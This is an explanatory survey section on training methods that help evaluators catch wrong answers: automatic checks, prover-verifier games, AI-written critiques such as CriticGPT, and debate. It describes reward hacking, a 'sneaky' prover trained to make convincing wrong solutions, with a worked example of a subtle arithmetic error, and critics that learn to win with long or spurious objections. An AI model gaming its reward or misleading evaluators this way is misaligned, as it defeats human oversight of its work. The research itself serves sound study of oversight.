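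## Kinds of feedback that make errors easier to catch

Training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing when evaluators judge partly by how an answer looks, the reward depends on the same features, the model can make an answer look right more easily than it can get it right, and the features that raise the reward also persuade people. Developers can try to change any of these conditions. One way is to collect ratings after the outcome, as in the shopping experiment. Researchers have also tried rewarding correct answers directly, training models to write solutions that are easy to check, giving evaluators a critique written by another model, and having two models argue opposite sides.

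### Rewarding correct answers directly

An automatic check makes the reward independent of how an answer looks, so a confident tone doesn't raise it. A program compares the model's final answer with the known result, or runs its code on a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The rest of the training resembles RLHF, often including the KL penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions that a database can answer as suitable domains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that these checks take almost no resources to run and advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can.

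By 2026, automatic checks were well established in mathematics and programming, but they had not replaced human approval elsewhere. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls training on a task reward the predominant way to improve language models through feedback from an environment, but it counts human feedback, learned preference models and language models' ratings as task rewards when the criteria are subjective, as in creative writing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) concludes that automatic checks complement RLHF because they usually capture only a narrow part of quality. These statements describe common practice and don't measure how much of a commercial model's training uses each kind of reward.

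A language model can also rate answers in place of a person, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, such as summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. RLAIF saves evaluators time but doesn't solve the original problem, because an AI judge can also approve wrong answers that look right.

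Many tasks fall between these extremes. For example, a program can check whether a travel plan stays within budget, but not whether its stops are interesting. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each request into a checklist, has a language model score each item, and trains on the average score. This improved results by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. But because averaging gives partial credit, an answer that meets nine requirements out of ten can earn 0.9 even if it misses the most important one.

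Automatic checks can also miss errors, as Wen and colleagues' two-test reward did. Writing a good check is particularly laborious for tasks in which a model operates a computer. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every check to return 0 for the computer's initial state and 1 for a finished example, but a check can meet both requirements and still accept a wrong result. For example, if the task is to rename a file, a check that looks only for the new name will also accept a copy that leaves the old file in place. *UI-Mate* therefore tests and repairs the checks in a separate step.

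Even a faultless check has limits as a source of reward. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training questions and reward on new ones was larger when a program supplied the reward than when a judge model did. A check of the final answer also doesn't reward the explanation. Wen and colleagues' control model, trained only on correctness, gave unconvincing arguments. Rewarding correctness alone can leave people without a way to check an answer when they must decide whether to rely on it.

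### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this loss directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved a problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The loss was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

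To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in pretraining. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns to raise the verifier's score in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
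3. Solutions from both roles join the training data for the next verifier. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data changes from round to round.

This weakens the link between the reward and how an answer looks. If a trick makes wrong solutions convincing in one round, the next verifier is trained on examples of it labelled as wrong. The method also relies on the fact that what convinces a model tends to convince people, which causes trouble in ordinary RLHF. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

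The exact reward mattered. The researchers took each solution's verifier score and subtracted the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the result was above zero, the prover received that amount when the solution suited its role and lost the same amount when it didn't. Any solution below the average received −1, even if it suited the role, so the prover had to be convincing before its role affected the reward. A version that put the role first worked less well. The researchers think the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize the role without checking the mathematics.

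| Prover rewarded for | Effect on its solutions | People's accuracy at judging them |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most accurate, but increasingly unreadable | Fell |
| Right and convincing | More accurate each round, still readable | Rose over the rounds, back to the starting model's level |
| Wrong and convincing | Errors became subtler | Fell over the rounds (pilot study) |
| Convincing only | Accuracy eventually collapsed in training | No significant change between rounds (pilot study) |

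The results for the first two kinds of training come from a study in which 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so contractors would not have become more accurate just by approving more solutions.

Errors in the sneaky solutions become harder to catch in later rounds. An early solution about exam times gets three sums wrong, including 45 + 90 = 110. A later one about painting a flat correctly adds up 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. It rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is orderly, and a reader with less than a minute to check it could easily accept the division.

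The evidence that such solutions also fooled people more often is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who judged the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy declined in later rounds, which fatigue might explain. Practice can't explain it, because practice should have made them more accurate. The result fits the idea that whatever fools a small model also fools people, although here the researchers rewarded the deception on purpose.

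Training for convincingness alone is the closest to ordinary RLHF, but the pilot doesn't show whether this training misled people. The pilot compared solutions from the ends of different training rounds, each of which used a different verifier, rather than solutions from before and after training.

The helpful prover, trained to write checkable solutions, was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues similarly had models reason privately before writing a solution for the judge, but they did not measure how easily people could check the solutions.

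The method also failed when the verifier was the wrong size. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read when it was as large as the prover. A greater limitation is that every round requires problems with known answers. Developers could train the model on problems that a program can check and hope that it also writes clearly on others, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this and used only one set of fairly easy problems.

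### Giving evaluators a critique

Critiques are meant to help evaluators approve fewer wrong answers that look correct. A second model reads the answer and lists possible errors, and a person decides which of them are real. A person may need an hour to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to confirm one that the second model has listed.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code to help people find bugs. They trained it with RLHF, but evaluators who can't spot a bug can't always tell whether a critique of it is right. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted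 bugs did much worse.

In tests, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

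CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. These reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, and contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques.

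False alarms become a bigger problem as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of wrong answers and invents one in 30% of right answers. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so most of its warnings are justified. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 8 wrong answers and 27 right ones. An evaluator who trusted every critique would then reject more than three right answers for each wrong one.

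The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that ordinary approval had missed many faults. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms.

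In a later experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the benefit of AI assistance disappeared after raters became better at the task. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique of a scientific paper covers a wide range of evidence but also influences which issues human supervisors focus on. A critique that misses the most serious flaw could draw their attention away from it.

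Such shared mistakes matter more in training than in a single review. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which a reward model could learn. They found that evaluators catch more errors with critiques, but they did not train a model on the resulting ratings to see whether it gives fewer convincing wrong answers, because the comparison would have been too expensive.

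### Why two opposed arguments can work better than one

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The method is meant to make it harder for a model to look right without being right. A false claim may sound good on its own, but making one is risky when the opponent earns reward by exposing it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared debate with a single advocate, using questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each side wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those. The single advocate had the same tool and the same total number of words, and argued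 for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one advocate, and 60% after seeing only the question and the options. Language models acting as judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions. Letting human judges question the debaters did not raise their accuracy further.

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by generating several and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made language model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single advocate.

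An example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a judge hears one advocate, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. The judge accepts the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time, and so is correct in (80 + 40)/2 = 60% of cases. Now suppose better arguments multiply the odds of acceptance by the same factor of four for both answers. The odds rise from 4 to 16 for the right answer and from 1.5 to 6 for the wrong one, so the judge accepts them 94% and 86% of the time. The judge's accuracy falls to 54%, close to the 50% that would result from accepting everything.

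In a debate, suppose the judge picks each side in proportion to the strength of its argument. With strengths of 4 for the right side and 1.5 for the wrong side, the right side wins 4/(4 + 1.5), or 73%, of the time. Multiplying both strengths by four leaves that rate unchanged. Greater persuasiveness therefore improves the judge's accuracy only if the right side gains more from it than the wrong side. Khan and colleagues observed this in debates, but with a single advocate, arguments for wrong answers improved more. They suggest that the models, which had already been through RLHF, were already good at arguing for right answers, so there was more room to improve the case for wrong ones.

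The quotation checker was probably essential to this result. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge without the text could not tell that it was invented. The checker confirms that a quotation is genuine but not that it is representative, so the judge still depends on the opponent to supply context. Human judges who chose wrongly after a debate most often did so because the debater on the right side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

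Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, but they had little time. Kirchner and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make time-limited judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues' success with debate may therefore not carry over to hurried readers who have the text.

### Newer studies with human judges

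*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text or a quotation checker. Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

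Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single advocate, judges became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and therefore a standard error of about 5 points. The other group had about 80 judges, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The groups also started at different levels of accuracy, which makes their improvements hard to compare.

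Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the debate data as small-group votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy further. Among language-model judges, larger panels did no better than small ones.

A single model arguing for one side seems to be a poor source of truth for people who start out unsure. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure people of true and false claims equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. People were rarely both confident and right, since they gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

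Debate has worked less reliably with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and gave no benefit in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

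### Training models through debate

Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments is a mild form of optimization, and training can expose weaknesses that selection does not. Kenton and colleagues therefore trained a model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in one role and argued that the solution was wrong in the other. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

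For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth, so it was getting worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar loss in their human evaluators. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

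| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 72.6% |
| Judge model with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and a perfect reward, although that gap was under five points. Its greater practical advantage is that accuracy did not collapse later in training. This matters because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop. However, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it was closer to the model's level than a layperson is to a specialist's.

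The critic can also learn to mislead. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge. The judge was therefore rejecting correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented the problem in this case, although a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

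Reward hacking was faster with a weaker judge, but adding a round in which the author answered the critique could offset this. A parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's accuracy rose, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy for the starting model, which may have led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning.

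Kenton and colleagues did not have people judge the trained model's solutions. The critic protected a judge model from being misled, but people may have different weaknesses. Testing whether a critic also protects people would take a study with human evaluators, like Wen and colleagues'.
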